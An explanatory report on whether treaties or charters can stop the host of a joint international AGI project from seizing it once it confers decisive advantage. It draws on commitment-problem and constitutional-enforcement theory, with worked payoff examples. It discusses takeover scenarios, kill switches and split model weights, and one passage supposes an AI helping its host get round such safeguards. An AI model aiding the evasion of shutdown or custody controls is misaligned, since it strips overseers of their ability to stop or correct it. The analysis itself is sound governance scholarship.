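# Can any governance design bind power over an asset that confers decisive advantage?

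## What does it mean to bind the holder of a decisive advantage?

Constitutions, treaties and company charters limit what powerful parties may do. Most rely on a force outside the party they limit, such as a court backed by police, a rival army or an electorate. Limits are harder to enforce when several parties jointly own something that would let whichever of them seized it overpower the rest. No one could then punish the seizure, so it is unclear why a written rule against it would have any effect. Political theorists have argued over versions of this problem since at least the seventeenth century, mostly about sovereigns and armies, and planners faced it in the 1940s when they tried to design shared control of the atomic bomb. The most discussed version today is a joint international project to build advanced AI.

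Some people think well-designed rules could bind the holder of a decisive advantage. Others think rules hold only while the members keep physical means of stopping one another. The two camps often use the same words for different things, so this section starts with definitions.

### Decisive advantage

The modern phrase comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which defines a "decisive strategic advantage" as technological and other superiority great enough for complete world domination. Here, a decisive advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to overpower all others together, however they respond. A state has only a large ordinary lead if it could defeat any single rival but not a coalition, or if its rivals could still answer an attack by destroying its cities.

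Others can still bargain with a party that has an ordinary lead. They can form alliances, arm themselves, withhold trade or threaten retaliation, so the leader has reasons to keep its agreements with them. A party with a decisive advantage no longer has those reasons.

Whether an advantage is decisive depends on what everyone else has. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, an encyclopedia entry, gives the example of a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 but might not suffice today. The entry also separates domination from destruction. A state may be able to wreck the world without being able to rule it, and ruling it may require safety from every present and future attack. There is also no sharp threshold for a decisive advantage. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, argues that reaching superintelligence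 (AI far beyond human ability) a week early would not by itself bring the United States or China supremacy, because the size of the gap in capabilities is what matters. A small gap could widen quickly, though, in an intelligence explosion, when AI that does AI research makes AI progress much faster.

An actor can hold such an advantage without having used it. Using it might lead to a "singleton", which Bostrom had earlier defined in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy from inside or outside. It could be a democratic world republic or a dictatorship. When a single state goes bad, other states may overtake it or intervene, some of its people may leave, and better-run societies offer a model for reform. A bad singleton would have none of these correctives, and Bostrom thinks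 that surveillance and other security technologies might make it permanently stable. If rules are to restrain such a power at all, they probably have to take effect before it exists.

### What "bind" can mean

Suppose a member of a joint project has promised not to take it over, and keeps the promise. The member's leaders may be unwilling to break it, out of principle, habit or loyalty. They may be willing but expect to lose more than they would gain. Or they may have no means of taking over the project. An observer sees a kept promise in all three cases, but the same change in circumstances can lead the member to break it in one case and not in another.

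The economic historian Douglass North put the general question as how to bind players to agreements "across space and time". His *Institutions and Credible Commitment* uses a distinction from the political scientist Kenneth Shepsle. A commitment is credible in the imperative sense if the party cannot act otherwise, because someone coerces it or because it has lost the freedom to choose. The standard example is Ulysses, whose crew tied him to the mast before the ship passed the Sirens. A commitment is credible in the motivational sense if the party still wants to honour it when the time comes, either because it is unwilling to break the rule or because it would lose by breaking it. North calls such a commitment self-enforcing. This report uses the term in the same sense, for an arrangement that each party finds it in its own interest to keep, given what the others will do. The opposite is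 a paper rule, which is backed only by the wish of those it binds to keep it.

A decisive advantage weakens some of these kinds of binding more than others. Coercion disappears, since by definition the others can no longer coerce the holder. So do most of the expected losses, because they would have come from the others' response. Unwillingness may survive, but the other members cannot verify it and a new government may not share it. Inability lasts only until the holder can undo whatever disables it, and a holder with overwhelming power and plenty of time can undo a good deal.

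North cautions that game theorists have only a "more or less trivial" solution, which is that agreements bind when the gains from keeping them exceed the gains from defecting. They have not explained how to bring that condition about. His example is an absolute ruler who would grow richer if his subjects trusted him not to confiscate their wealth. The ruler can make it in his interest to keep his word, or he can bind himself irreversibly by handing rights and coercive power to the subjects or their representatives. In the second case he gives up part of the means of breaking his word, rather than just promising not to use them.

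### Deciding, holding and stopping

Power over an asset has at least three parts. The first is the power to decide how it is used, which depends on who votes, with what weight, and by what majority. The second is custody, or physical possession. For an AI system, that means having the computers and the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained system and that anyone with enough computers can run. The third is the power to prevent or interrupt the asset's use without being able to use it oneself. A party can have any one of these powers without the others. A shareholder can vote on how a factory is used without being able to enter it by force, and a neighbour who controls its electricity supply can shut it down without having a vote or a key.

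In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) further divides the power to stop an AI system into the legal authority to halt it and the technical capacity to do so. In one of his cases, different parties held the two. In June 2026 the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. Only the company could carry out the order, and because it could not sort its users by nationality, it withdrew the models from everyone. The order worked because Anthropic obeyed it, and the government was far stronger than the company. If weaker states ordered the holder of a decisive advantage to stop, they would have authority in Perez's sense, but neither the capacity to carry out the order themselves nor the strength to make the holder obey.

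People who draft charters usually specify who has the power to decide and say little about anything else. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which aims to limit AI rather than build it jointly, has detailed rules for decisions. Its Executive Council acts proactively only by consensus, each council member may veto the technical body's decisions, and the council can recall the Director-General. These provisions establish whose consent a lawful decision needs, but they cannot determine what happens when a party with the necessary machines acts without that consent, which is the case at issue here.

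### The running case

Several states start a joint project to build AGI, meaning here AI that can do essentially all economically useful intellectual work. They fund it together and share the votes. Most or much of the computing equipment is on the territory of one member, the host. Once the project succeeds, the host's government sends its people into the data centres, locks out the foreign staff and runs the AI on its own orders. The other members still have their votes, but the body they vote in no longer controls anything. This is seizure, in which one member breaks the rules to take sole control of the joint asset.

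Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes a concrete version of the case in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The United States would found the project with eight allies, including the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, which are important to making advanced chips. The project would be modelled on Intelsat, the international body that built the first global satellite communications network. The United States would hold 52% of the votes and about half of the computers. According to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), it would "call the shots day to day", while the other members would have real influence over a few major decisions. The author acknowledges that the United States might take full control of the data centres after creating AGI.

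Under the treaty text appended to the proposal, the other members' votes would do little to bind the United States. Enforcing the project's own agreements is a major decision that requires two-thirds of the votes, and the other members together have at most 48%. They could not lawfully enforce anything against the United States unless it voted with them. The proposal also includes physical safeguards, such as kill switches that let someone other than the operator shut down the computers running the AI. The treaty text fixes the votes, the ownership of the models and the location of the computers, but it omits these safeguards.

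Definitions of AGI differ in ways that affect the stakes. Forethought's proposal requires a system that does essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* requires a system that matches the most capable humans at essentially all economically relevant cognitive tasks, without mentioning cost. Neither definition mentions military power, so a project could meet either one without giving anyone a decisive advantage.

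Other writers have proposed different forms of joint development. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) recommends that "bridge powers", states without the scale of the leaders, pool their computing power for training to reach the frontier. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers a single global project but notes that, if successful, it could become powerful relative to any one signatory state. This danger comes from the project itself, including its board and staff, rather than from seizure by the host.

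### The first AGI project as a world government

In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar describe the most extreme version of the second danger. They argue that the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government without anyone planning it.

If alignment is achievable, meaning that developers can make an AI system pursue the goals they intend, someone must choose those goals. The obvious arrangement gives the project's governing board the last word, including over later changes. The board would then control how its AI systems and their successors behave. In a large intelligence explosion, AGI would lead quickly to superintelligence, and the project would gain a decisive advantage unless others checked it in time. MacAskill and Hadshar suggest, and call it speculative, that such a project might automate more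 than 99% of the economy, raise an army very rapidly, disarm other military powers without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from building superintelligence. The project might also hand power back, for instance by publishing the model weights, but they write that this "would be the project's choice".

They say the explosion would have to be fast, last long enough to carry the AI well beyond its rivals, and take place largely inside the project, without depending on help that outsiders could withhold. They claim only that present evidence cannot rule out these conditions. They also list other outcomes, including one in which progress hits bottlenecks, competitors catch up and existing governments cope.

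MacAskill and Hadshar think a project run by a private company is the least likely to end up governing the world, because the company's own government is far stronger at the outset and can watch it or take it over. A government's project has no stronger authority above it, though other countries might still threaten war or cut off parts needed to make chips. A coalition that includes the chip-making countries is less exposed to those threats. They still favour a coalition of democracies, because its members could oppose one another's worst impulses. Their preferred arrangement therefore has weaker outside checks and depends more on its members to check one another.

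In a footnote to the forum version of *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) suppose a 20% chance that the leader of a democracy would try to turn a joint AGI project into an autocracy. If *n* leaders must all agree, the chance falls to 0.2 to the power *n*, or 0.16% with four countries. The calculation assumes that the leaders' inclinations are independent and that no leader can act alone, which is the point in dispute. If only the host can seize the project, the chance is 20%, the same as for a project run by one country. If any of the four could seize it alone, the chance that at least one leader would want to is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%. Adding members makes the project safer only if something stops each of them from acting alone.

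Readers of the forum version raised related doubts. One, writing as Ebenezer Dukakis, warned that politics across democracies might merge into a single contest with a single point of failure, and urged a design that could withstand many simultaneous failures, especially correlated ones. Another pointed out that nobody has tested democratic government where officials could gain so much power so quickly. MacAskill and Hadshar say they hold their recommendations weakly and call the note a work in progress. They also concede that a government-led project might concentrate power further, since governments face fewer checks than companies do.

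### Answers on offer

The most pessimistic answer is that no design can bind the holder, because every rule needs an enforcer and no one can enforce a rule against a party that can overpower everyone else. This argument is hard to dispute once a member has seized the asset. It is less conclusive before then, when no member has sole control and the members can still choose who holds which machines.

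Others reply that rules can be self-enforcing. A member that tries to seize the project may fail, and if the consequences of failure are bad enough, even a government with no scruples does better by keeping the rules. This holds only while the outcome of an attempt remains uncertain. There may also be too little time. In North's account, rulers came to keep their promises as reputation and trust built up over a very long period, but an intelligence explosion might leave the members only months or a few years.

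A more demanding view is that a design binds only if physical control is balanced, so that no member can use the asset alone and several can stop its use. This covers custody and stopping, two powers that charters cover poorly. Examples include Forethought's kill switches and its suggestion of splitting encrypted model weights among the founders. Such devices might not stop a determined host that has the buildings, the engineers and perhaps the AI's help in getting round them.

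Some trust professional norms, meaning the habits and convictions of the officials, soldiers and engineers whose cooperation a seizure would need. The favourite example is the United States after 1945, which had the only atomic bombs and did not use them to conquer the world. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* attributes this restraint to ethical, political and normative constraints. The example is weaker if the monopoly never gave the United States a decisive advantage, and it may not have, because the stockpile was small and the Soviet army was large.

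The remaining answer is that the advantage will not be decisive. The political scientist James Fearon argues in his chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that AGI is unlikely to free any state from the threat of nuclear retaliation. If he is right, members with nuclear weapons, or with allies willing to use them, could still punish a seizure, and the joint project would pose the familiar problem of holding a strong state to its agreements.

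## Why might a promise made before the advantage be broken after it?

If Fearon is wrong about nuclear retaliation and the host of a joint project does gain a decisive advantage, the host may break the treaty even if it signed in good faith and the treaty gives it more than it could have had alone. Once the AI works, keeping the treaty will mean giving up a great deal, and breaking it may bring no penalty. The other members can foresee this when they sign. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which a bargain that all would prefer fails because one party will later be able to gain by breaking it.

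### Why foresight defeats the bargain

The standard account comes from the study of why states go to war. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100. The stronger would win a war with probability 80%, and fighting would cost each side 10. War is then worth 70 to the stronger state and 10 to the weaker, so both would do better under any division that gives the stronger between 70 and 90. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked what stops rational governments from agreeing to such a division. One answer is that they have private information about their strength and resolve, and reasons to misrepresent it. The other is that they may know the right division but be unable to trust each other to keep to it.

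Some prizes seem impossible to divide, and sole command of an AI system might be one. Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that conflict over such prizes is also a commitment problem. Two states could draw lots for the prize, with the same odds as a war and none of the damage. Both would prefer the lottery to war, but the loser might refuse to hand over the prize.

Fearon's main example is preventive war. State A is weak today but will be strong tomorrow, and state B could attack today with fair odds of winning. To avoid an attack, A offers B a generous share now and forever. B can count on today's share, but tomorrow A will be able to demand more, and B will have to agree because fighting would then leave it even worse off. B foresees this. If it expects to lose enough power relative to the harm it would suffer in a war, it attacks now, even though both states would have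 preferred A's original offer if A could be relied on to keep it.

This problem can arise without deception or unusual greed. Fearon assumes that both states know each other's strength and motives, and that both want to avoid the losses of fighting. B fears the peace it would have to accept later, not an attack by A. So a host cannot solve the problem just by convincing its partners that it means well today, because the temptation to break its promise comes from the position it will be in later.

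Some historical evidence supports this account. In 1939 Stalin asked Finland for a few small islands, apparently to defend Leningrad. Finland refused, largely because the Finns expected him to use the islands to press for more. Fearon thinks this may have contributed to a war that both governments wanted to avoid. He also thinks German fear of Russia's growing strength made Berlin more willing to risk war in 1914, but probably did not cause the war by itself.

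The same reasoning applies within a state. In *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003), the economist Daron Acemoglu asked why societies so often keep wasteful policies when everyone could share the gains from better ones. In private business, people can usually bargain to an efficient outcome because a court will enforce the contract. Acemoglu answers that no court can enforce a contract against whoever controls the state. A ruler who sells his subjects a promise of good policy but keeps his power can take the money and break the promise. If he gives up power in return for a pension, his former subjects can stop paying it. Similarly, the host of a joint project cannot guarantee that it will share control later, and if it gives up control first, it cannot be sure of getting what the others promised in exchange.

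*The Political Coase Theorem*, a laboratory experiment on this idea, found that players reached better outcomes when they had more ways to commit themselves, even when using them required redistributing political power. This is some evidence that the main obstacle is commitment. It is less helpful for working out how to overcome that obstacle here, because laboratory players have an experimenter to hold them to the rules of the game.

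### How large and fast the shift must be

Power is always shifting a little, yet most bargains survive. Powell gives a condition for when they fail. Suppose two parties share a benefit of size 1 every year. They value each year at a fraction δ of the year before, so the whole stream is worth *B* = 1/(1 − δ). With δ = 0.9, *B* is 10. Let *M*₁ and *M*₂ be what each party could secure by fighting.

Party 1 is weak now and about to become strong. To keep party 2 from fighting today, it can hand over this year's entire benefit. It can also promise future benefits, but only those left over after it has taken what it could then win by force, because it would never settle for less. The most it can credibly offer is therefore 1 + δ[*B* − *M*₁(next year)]. If party 2 could get more than this by fighting now, it fights. Rearranged, the bargain fails when

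δ*M*₁(next year) − *M*₁(now) > *B* − [*M*₁(now) + *M*₂(now)].

The left side measures how far power shifts in a year, and the right side is what the two parties save by not fighting. Powell finds that this condition also explains the breakdowns in earlier models of coups, civil wars and surprise attacks.

For two patient states that would lose a fraction *d* of everything in a war, the condition for war is Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*, where Δ is the rise in the growing state's chance of winning. If war would destroy a fifth of the total, a rise of more than 25 percentage points is enough to cause it. If war would destroy half, no rise is enough, because even after its rise the growing state would leave its rival a sizable share to avoid such a destructive war.

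A decisive advantage removes that last protection. Suppose *B* = 10, war destroys half of everything, and party 1 is certain to win next year. If winning would still destroy half, party 1 could secure only 5 by force, so the most it can credibly offer today is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. If it could disarm everyone without destroying anything, it could take all 10, and the most it can credibly offer falls to 1, a single year's benefit. A rival with a 30% chance of winning today expects 1.5 from fighting, so it would accept 5.5 but reject 1.

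*An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) calls large and rapid economic shifts in power "exceedingly rare". If AI spreads through the world's economies as slowly as electricity did, the commitment problem may be no worse than the ones states already live with. The problem becomes severe if an intelligence explosion takes place mostly inside one project and mostly within one member's reach.

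### Why repeated dealing stops working

Most promises between states hold even though no court enforces them, because the parties expect to deal with each other again. Suppose cooperation is worth 3 a year to each of two states, and either could cheat once for a gain of 10, after which the other would stop cooperating for good. If each state values a gain next year at 0.9 times the same gain today (a discount factor of δ = 0.9), continued cooperation is worth 30 and cheating is worth 10. The more a government values the future, the stronger its reason to keep the promise. Trading partners and allies can punish a cheat in this way, and so can subjects who act together against a ruler.

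If cheating leaves the victim unable to withhold anything, the cheat takes 10 this year and 10 every year after, which is worth 100. Caring about the future then favours cheating, because the prize lasts as long as the punishment would have. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back and would next prefer that they leave each other alone. Because a dead man cannot retaliate, repetition cannot make peace safe for them, however long they expect to live.

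Third parties usually give a government a reason to keep its promises, because if it cheats one partner it loses standing with others and gets worse terms in later dealings. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a forum post that applies Fearon's argument to AI, points out that a decisive advantage also removes this check, even for treaties the holder signed earlier. Its author thinks a country that developed superintelligence alone would more likely than not gain such an advantage. On this view, other states would be content with someone else's superintelligence if the owner could guarantee to share its benefits and leave them alone, and they consider war because the owner can't guarantee this.

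### A break-even test

Between an ordinary lead and a decisive one, a member might try to take the project and fail. The following test is this report's own illustration, with made-up numbers. Let keeping the rules be worth *S* to a member, a successful seizure *W*, and a failed one −*L*. If the attempt succeeds with probability *q*, it is worth *qW* − (1 − *q*)*L*. This exceeds *S* only when

*q* > (*S* + *L*)/(*W* + *L*).

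The right-hand side is the break-even chance, the probability of success above which an attempt has a higher expected value than keeping the rules. With *S* = 8, *W* = 20 and *L* = 20, the break-even chance is 28/40, or 70%. If failure brings no loss, so that *L* = 0, it falls to 8/20, or 40%.

Zero on this scale is the position of a member that loses its place in the project but suffers no further harm. For the host in the running case, *S* covers its share of the project's income, its 52% of the votes, and the continued cooperation of the allies who make its chips. *W* is the value of running the AI alone, minus the cost of taking it. *L* is the harm from a failed attempt beyond losing its place in the project, such as an end to chip supplies, a war, or the fall of the host's government.

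| Case | *S* | *W* | *L* | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 8 | 20 | 20 | 70% |
| Failure costs only the lost share | 8 | 20 | 0 | 40% |
| Sole control is worth twice as much | 8 | 40 | 20 | 47% |
| Members offer a larger share | 14 | 20 | 20 | 85% |
| Penalty five times as heavy | 8 | 20 | 100 | 90% |

Heavier penalties raise the break-even chance of success, but never to 100% while *W* is larger than *S*. A member government that is certain of success does not expect to incur *L*, so penalties of any size can deter only governments that think they might fail. A government may also overestimate or underestimate its chances.

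The values are also those of whoever makes the decision. Powell describes a state with two factions, where the faction in office may choose a war that is bad for the country because winning would improve its chance of staying in office. A ruling party that expects to lose the next election could likewise value *W* much more than its country would. However, officials with scruples would value a seizure at less than 20, and cautious ones would want better odds than the formula requires.

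### Why those about to fall behind may strike first

*S* depends partly on what the other members do. Suppose the host in the base case believes there is a 25% chance that another member will seize the project first and leave the host at −20. Keeping the rules is then worth 0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 20 = 1, and the break-even chance drops from 70% to about 53%. A government that doesn't want to rule alone may therefore attempt a seizure because it fears that another member will.

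In Fearon's extreme case, no peaceful division holds because striking first raises a state's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs of war, measured as a share of what is at stake. If a side wins 70% of the time when it attacks and 30% when the other does, the combined costs must be at least 40% of the stakes for any division to last. He doubts that leaders often face this situation. European governments in 1914 seem to have believed strongly in striking first, yet they had lived at peace for years with the same weapons. The danger might be greater with AI, because the members would not have spent years at peace with the technology.

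States outside the project have a similar motive. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, derive it from the usual case for an American race to superintelligence. That case assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put survival first. On those assumptions, a nuclear-armed rival that sees the project nearing success would expect to lose its deterrent for good, and would have to act while the deterrent still works. Katzke and Futerman think it might attack data centres and chip factories with cyber, conventional or even tactical nuclear weapons, hoping to keep the war limited. They also cite a war game in which players who had fallen behind regularly turned to military attack.

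They consider how the leader might avoid this. Its rivals might not grasp what superintelligence means, but then the leader would have no reason to race them. It might keep the project secret, but that would be hard because satellites can see the construction and spies can approach the staff. Or the rivals might believe they could still win, but that requires a race so close that nobody has time for safety. Good security may even make an attack more likely, since a rival that can steal the research has less reason to bomb it.

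Much of the reasoning in *The Manhattan Trap* about separate national projects also applies to a joint one. A coalition of democracies would frighten the states it left out. Inside the coalition, the members that supply chips and money would have the most influence before the AI works, and could foresee losing it afterward. If they came to distrust the host, their best option would be to withhold parts or sabotage the project early.

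Governments may not act readily on all this. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that policymakers with no experience of a decisive AI advantage may dismiss it as science fiction. Yet it says they might still risk nuclear war to prevent one, as the United States did over missiles in Cuba, especially if they could see that a rival's AI was going through an intelligence explosion. In *The Armed Peace*, Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object that the theory itself does not explain how fighting would solve the commitment problem. I think this is the better objection for AI. Bombing a data centre delays a project, but the loser can rebuild, and unless the attack also changes who can build what, the same fear returns with the next project.

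Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about restraint. They compare the choice to race with a trust dilemma, a game in which each side wants to cooperate if it expects the other to. In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will. They rely on inspection rather than promises, because they think no realistic commitment could change the payoffs when survival is at stake. Inspection would let each side see that the other was holding back. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) also concludes from a formal model that a moratorium can serve a state's own interest, though it finds limited room for one at present.

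Much depends on the payoff of 2 for racing alone. Katzke and Futerman keep it low because a lone racer might provoke a war, lose control of its AI or destroy its own democracy. Those are good reasons not to start building, but they apply less well to a host deciding whether to seize a system that the joint project has already built and shown to be controllable. If acting alone were worth 20 instead of 2, a state would do better to break the agreement whatever it expected the other to do, and inspection would reveal the breach without preventing it.

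A promise may be useful even if it is not certain to be kept. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could credibly commit not to trample its adversaries after gaining a decisive advantage. If adversaries are confident that it will gain one and abuse it, the paper finds that credible commitment looks hard, though perhaps feasible with great political effort and technical breakthroughs. If they are unsure, which the paper treats as more realistic, modest reassurance might keep their fear below the level at which they would start a war. That could prevent an early attack, but it would not bind the United States once it had the advantage.

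### Side payments, gradual transfer and hostages

The simplest remedy is to pay the stronger party to behave. In the break-even test, raising the host's share from 8 to 14 lifts the threshold from 70% to 85%. Payments work well while the host still needs what the others supply, since they can stop paying if it misbehaves. Once it can take the same things by force, the payments give it no reason to hold back. Payments from the host to the members it is overtaking are subject to Powell's limit. The host can hand over a great deal today, but it cannot credibly promise anything it could later take back, and with a decisive advantage it could probably take back today's payment too.

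Transferring the sources of power themselves helps more. Fearon interprets the old European practice of "compensation" this way. A state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too, which gave them less reason to attack it. A rising state can be better off giving away part of its new strength if this prevents a war. For a joint project, that might mean moving computers or model weights to other members as the AI improves.

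In theory, moving in small steps is safer still. Powell discusses a later model of Fearon's in which two states bargain over territory that brings military strength, so each concession leads to another demand. The weaker state never fights as long as small concessions cause only small changes in power, because each new demand leaves it no worse off than fighting would. War becomes possible when one more concession causes a jump in power, for example because it includes a mountain pass. In Fearon's version, a jump of any size can cause a war if the states are patient enough. Powell shows that this result depends on treating the losses from war as negligible over the long run. If war destroys a fraction *d* of the benefits, the jump must be at least *d*/(1 − *d*) to cause a war, or 25 percentage points when *d* is a fifth.

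So gradual transfer works only if no single step in AI progress puts one member out of reach of the rest. An intelligence explosion could produce such a step between two board meetings. Small steps can also add up to an outcome the members never intended. In Fearon's model, the weaker state keeps the peace by accepting one demand after another, and nothing guarantees that the demands stop before it has lost nearly everything. A host could gain control of a joint project in the same way, without ever seizing it.

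The remaining possibility is a hostage, something the host values and places in the others' hands, and forfeits if it breaks the rules. If the others can keep or destroy the hostage even after a successful seizure, the break-even chance becomes (*S* + *L* + *H*)/(*W* + *L*), where *H* is the hostage's value. In the base case, a hostage worth 12 raises that chance to 100%, which no ordinary penalty can do, so even a host certain of success gains nothing by attempting a seizure.

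But a host that has overpowered everyone can usually take its property back. If success restores the hostage, the formula becomes (*S* + *L* + *H*)/(*W* + *L* + *H*), and the same hostage raises the break-even chance only from 70% to about 77%. Factories on allied soil and money in foreign banks are hostages of this weaker kind. The members must also be willing to carry out the threat when doing so gains them nothing, and the host must trust them not to keep the hostage while the host behaves well.

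The hostages most likely to survive a seizure are the host's own cities, threatened by another member's second-strike force, meaning nuclear weapons placed so that enough survive a surprise attack to retaliate. If that threat still works after the seizure, the host never had a decisive advantage. Maintaining the threat also costs money every year, and Powell describes this cost as a separate route to war, because a state may attack if it finds permanent deterrence more expensive than trying to remove the threat. Eisenhower considered this in 1953, when he wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or into "some form of dictatorial government".

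## How can a constitution hold when nobody stands above it?

Some governments that command an army have kept to constitutional limits for generations. This needs explaining because, if no court can enforce a contract against whoever controls the state, as Acemoglu argued, no court can enforce a constitution against them either. One explanation, which political scientists developed mainly from the late 1980s, is that the ruler's own subjects and officials enforce the limits when they act together, and the constitution helps them do so.

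The idea goes back at least to the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume, who asked in *Of the First Principles of Government* how a few people can govern so many so easily. He thought the governed always have more force, so rulers "have nothing to support them but opinion". He thought this was true even of despots. A sultan of Egypt could drive his unarmed subjects like cattle, but he had to persuade his Mamluk soldiers, and a Roman emperor had to persuade his guard.

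Hume used "opinion" to mean people's beliefs that the government is useful, that it has a right to rule, and that owners have a right to their property. He treated fear as secondary because a tyrant can overpower only a few people by himself, so people have reason to fear him only if they presume that others will obey him. If enough of them stopped presuming this at the same time, he would have only his own strength to enforce his orders.

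### Coordination instead of contract

The political theorist Russell Hardin turned this thought into an account of constitutions in a 1989 essay, "Why a Constitution?". He thought a constitution is less like a contract than like a rule about which side of the road to drive on. A contract usually needs an enforcer, because it binds people who would each like to take the benefit without doing their part. The traffic rule needs much less enforcement, because each driver wants to be on the side the others use.

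Hardin's later paper, *Social Yes; Contract No* (2014), describes the founding of a constitution as a massive act of coordination. Once a constitution has lasted a while, most people do better by accepting it than by trying to get everyone to move to different rules. Anyone who defies it is worse off even if no official punishes them. If a general declares himself president, for example, banks may refuse his signature and clerks may ignore his letters simply because they expect everyone else to do the same.

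Ordeshook (1992), in *Constitutional Stability*, adopted Hardin's idea because it explains how a constitution can be self-enforcing better than the idea of a social contract does. If a constitution were a contract, its parties would need another agreement to enforce it, and then another to enforce that one.

The traffic comparison leaves out conflict, however. No driver gains by being the only one on the wrong side of the road, whereas a ruler can gain a great deal by breaking a constitution. A useful theory has to include a ruler who wants to cheat and subjects whose interests differ.

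### A ruler and two groups

In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, Weingast (1997) built a game with both features. A ruler moves first and may leave two groups alone, take wealth from both, or take from one and give the other a share. The groups then decide at the same time whether to challenge him. A group loses something by challenging, and the challenge succeeds only if both groups take part.

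Cason and Mui (2012) tested this game in the laboratory in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*. Each successful theft costs the victim 6 but gains the ruler only 3, because half of the wealth is destroyed. When the ruler robs only one group, he gives 1 of the 3 to the other group. The table shows each player's gain or loss compared with a ruler who leaves everyone alone. It assumes, for illustration, that a challenge costs each challenger 1.

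| Ruler's move | Groups' response | Ruler | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes from both | Neither challenges | +6 | −6 | −6 |
| Takes from both | Only A challenges | +6 | −7 | −6 |
| Takes from both | Both challenge | Attempt fails | −1 | −1 |
| Takes from A, pays B | Neither challenges | +2 | −6 | +1 |
| Takes from A, pays B | Only A challenges | +2 | −7 | +1 |
| Takes from A, pays B | Both challenge | Attempt fails | −1 | −1 |

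Suppose the ruler takes from both groups. If both challenge, each loses only 1, and neither would do better by staying at home. If both stay at home, each loses 6, and neither would do better by challenging alone. With these payoffs, a group should challenge if it thinks there is more than a one-in-six chance that the other will. But if each group expects the other to stay at home, both will submit.

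Buying off one group is safer for the ruler. Group B now gains 1 by standing aside and loses 1 by helping A, so if it cares only about its own payoff, it stands aside whatever A does. A can predict this, so it gives up too. If the players meet only once, the game has three equilibria (outcomes in which no player gains by changing course alone). In one the ruler robs both groups, and in the other two he robs one and pays the other. He doesn't respect everyone's rights in any of them, although that outcome has the largest total wealth.

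A host could treat its partners the same way. It might shut one chip-making member out of the project and offer another a permanent share of the AI's services in return for spare parts. If an embargo needs both members to succeed, the second has the same reasons as group B to stay out of the quarrel.

Weingast's remedy is repetition. B may defend A today so that A will defend B later, but only if B expects to be a victim eventually. Suppose that each group values a gain or loss next year at 0.9 times the same gain or loss this year, and B believes that if it stands aside once, mutual defence will collapse and the ruler will take 6 from each group every year from then on. By standing aside, B gains 1 now and loses 54 later, whereas it loses only 1 by joining a successful challenge, so it helps A. But if B believes that the ruler will go on paying it 1 every year, standing aside is worth 10,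 and B does not help.

Repeated play can also help the ruler. Cason and Mui point out that he can remember which group resisted and make it his next victim, and players in the ruler's position did this in their experiment. Repeated play reduced divide-and-conquer compared with a single round, but rulers still tried it at least half the time. When the experimenters shuffled the groups' labels each round, so that the ruler could not tell who had resisted, the favoured group resisted significantly more often.

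Communication helped more. When the experimenters let the two groups privately signal whether they intended to challenge, attempts to divide them fell substantially, even though the messages were not binding. The favoured group's message had the most effect, since its loyalty was the one in doubt. Standard theory predicts that such talk is useless in a single round, because B has no reason to keep its word. Cason and Mui suggest that some people will accept a loss to stop a ruler they think is behaving badly, and that talking lets them identify each other. In a later experiment, Cason and Mui replaced each individual player with a group that had to decide jointly, and rates of resistance and divide-and-conquer stayed the same. This slightly strengthens the case for applying the results to governments, though the stakes in a laboratory are only a few dollars.

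### What a written line adds

In the laboratory everyone can see when the ruler has robbed someone, but in politics people often dispute whether he has. If a king raises an old tax without asking parliament, merchants may call it theft while landowners call it an emergency measure. Weingast's groups have different interests, so left to themselves they will probably disagree about which acts are abuses, and a ruler can exploit that disagreement.

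The economist Thomas Schelling had shown how people can coordinate without agreeing on what is best. If something draws everyone's attention to one solution, each person has reason to choose it because the others probably will. A written rule can do this by giving the groups a common answer to whether the ruler has gone too far, and each group knows that the other has read the same text. In this theory, the rule works by changing what each group expects the other to do. It has no force of its own, which fits Madison's dismissal of bare written limits as "parchment barriers".

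The less the ruler takes, the surer each group must be that the other will join a challenge. If the ruler takes 1.25 from each group instead of 6, and a challenge still costs 1, a group should challenge only if it is more than 80% sure that the other will too. A cautious ruler would therefore take a little at a time, so that each step is hardly worth challenging.

Simple rules should also work better than fair but vague ones. A ban on all taxes without parliament's consent is easier to police than a ban on unreasonable taxes. In a joint AI project, a clause requiring the host to use the system "for the benefit of all" would give the other members little to coordinate on. They could coordinate much more easily on a clause that no member's inspectors may be kept out of any data centre for even an hour.

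### Conditions for lasting

Most democratic constitutions fail. Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast (2012), in *Democratization and Countermajoritarian Institutions*, estimate that half of those adopted between 1789 and 2005 lasted no more than sixteen years. If the risk of failure stayed constant, only one in eight would last forty-eight years.

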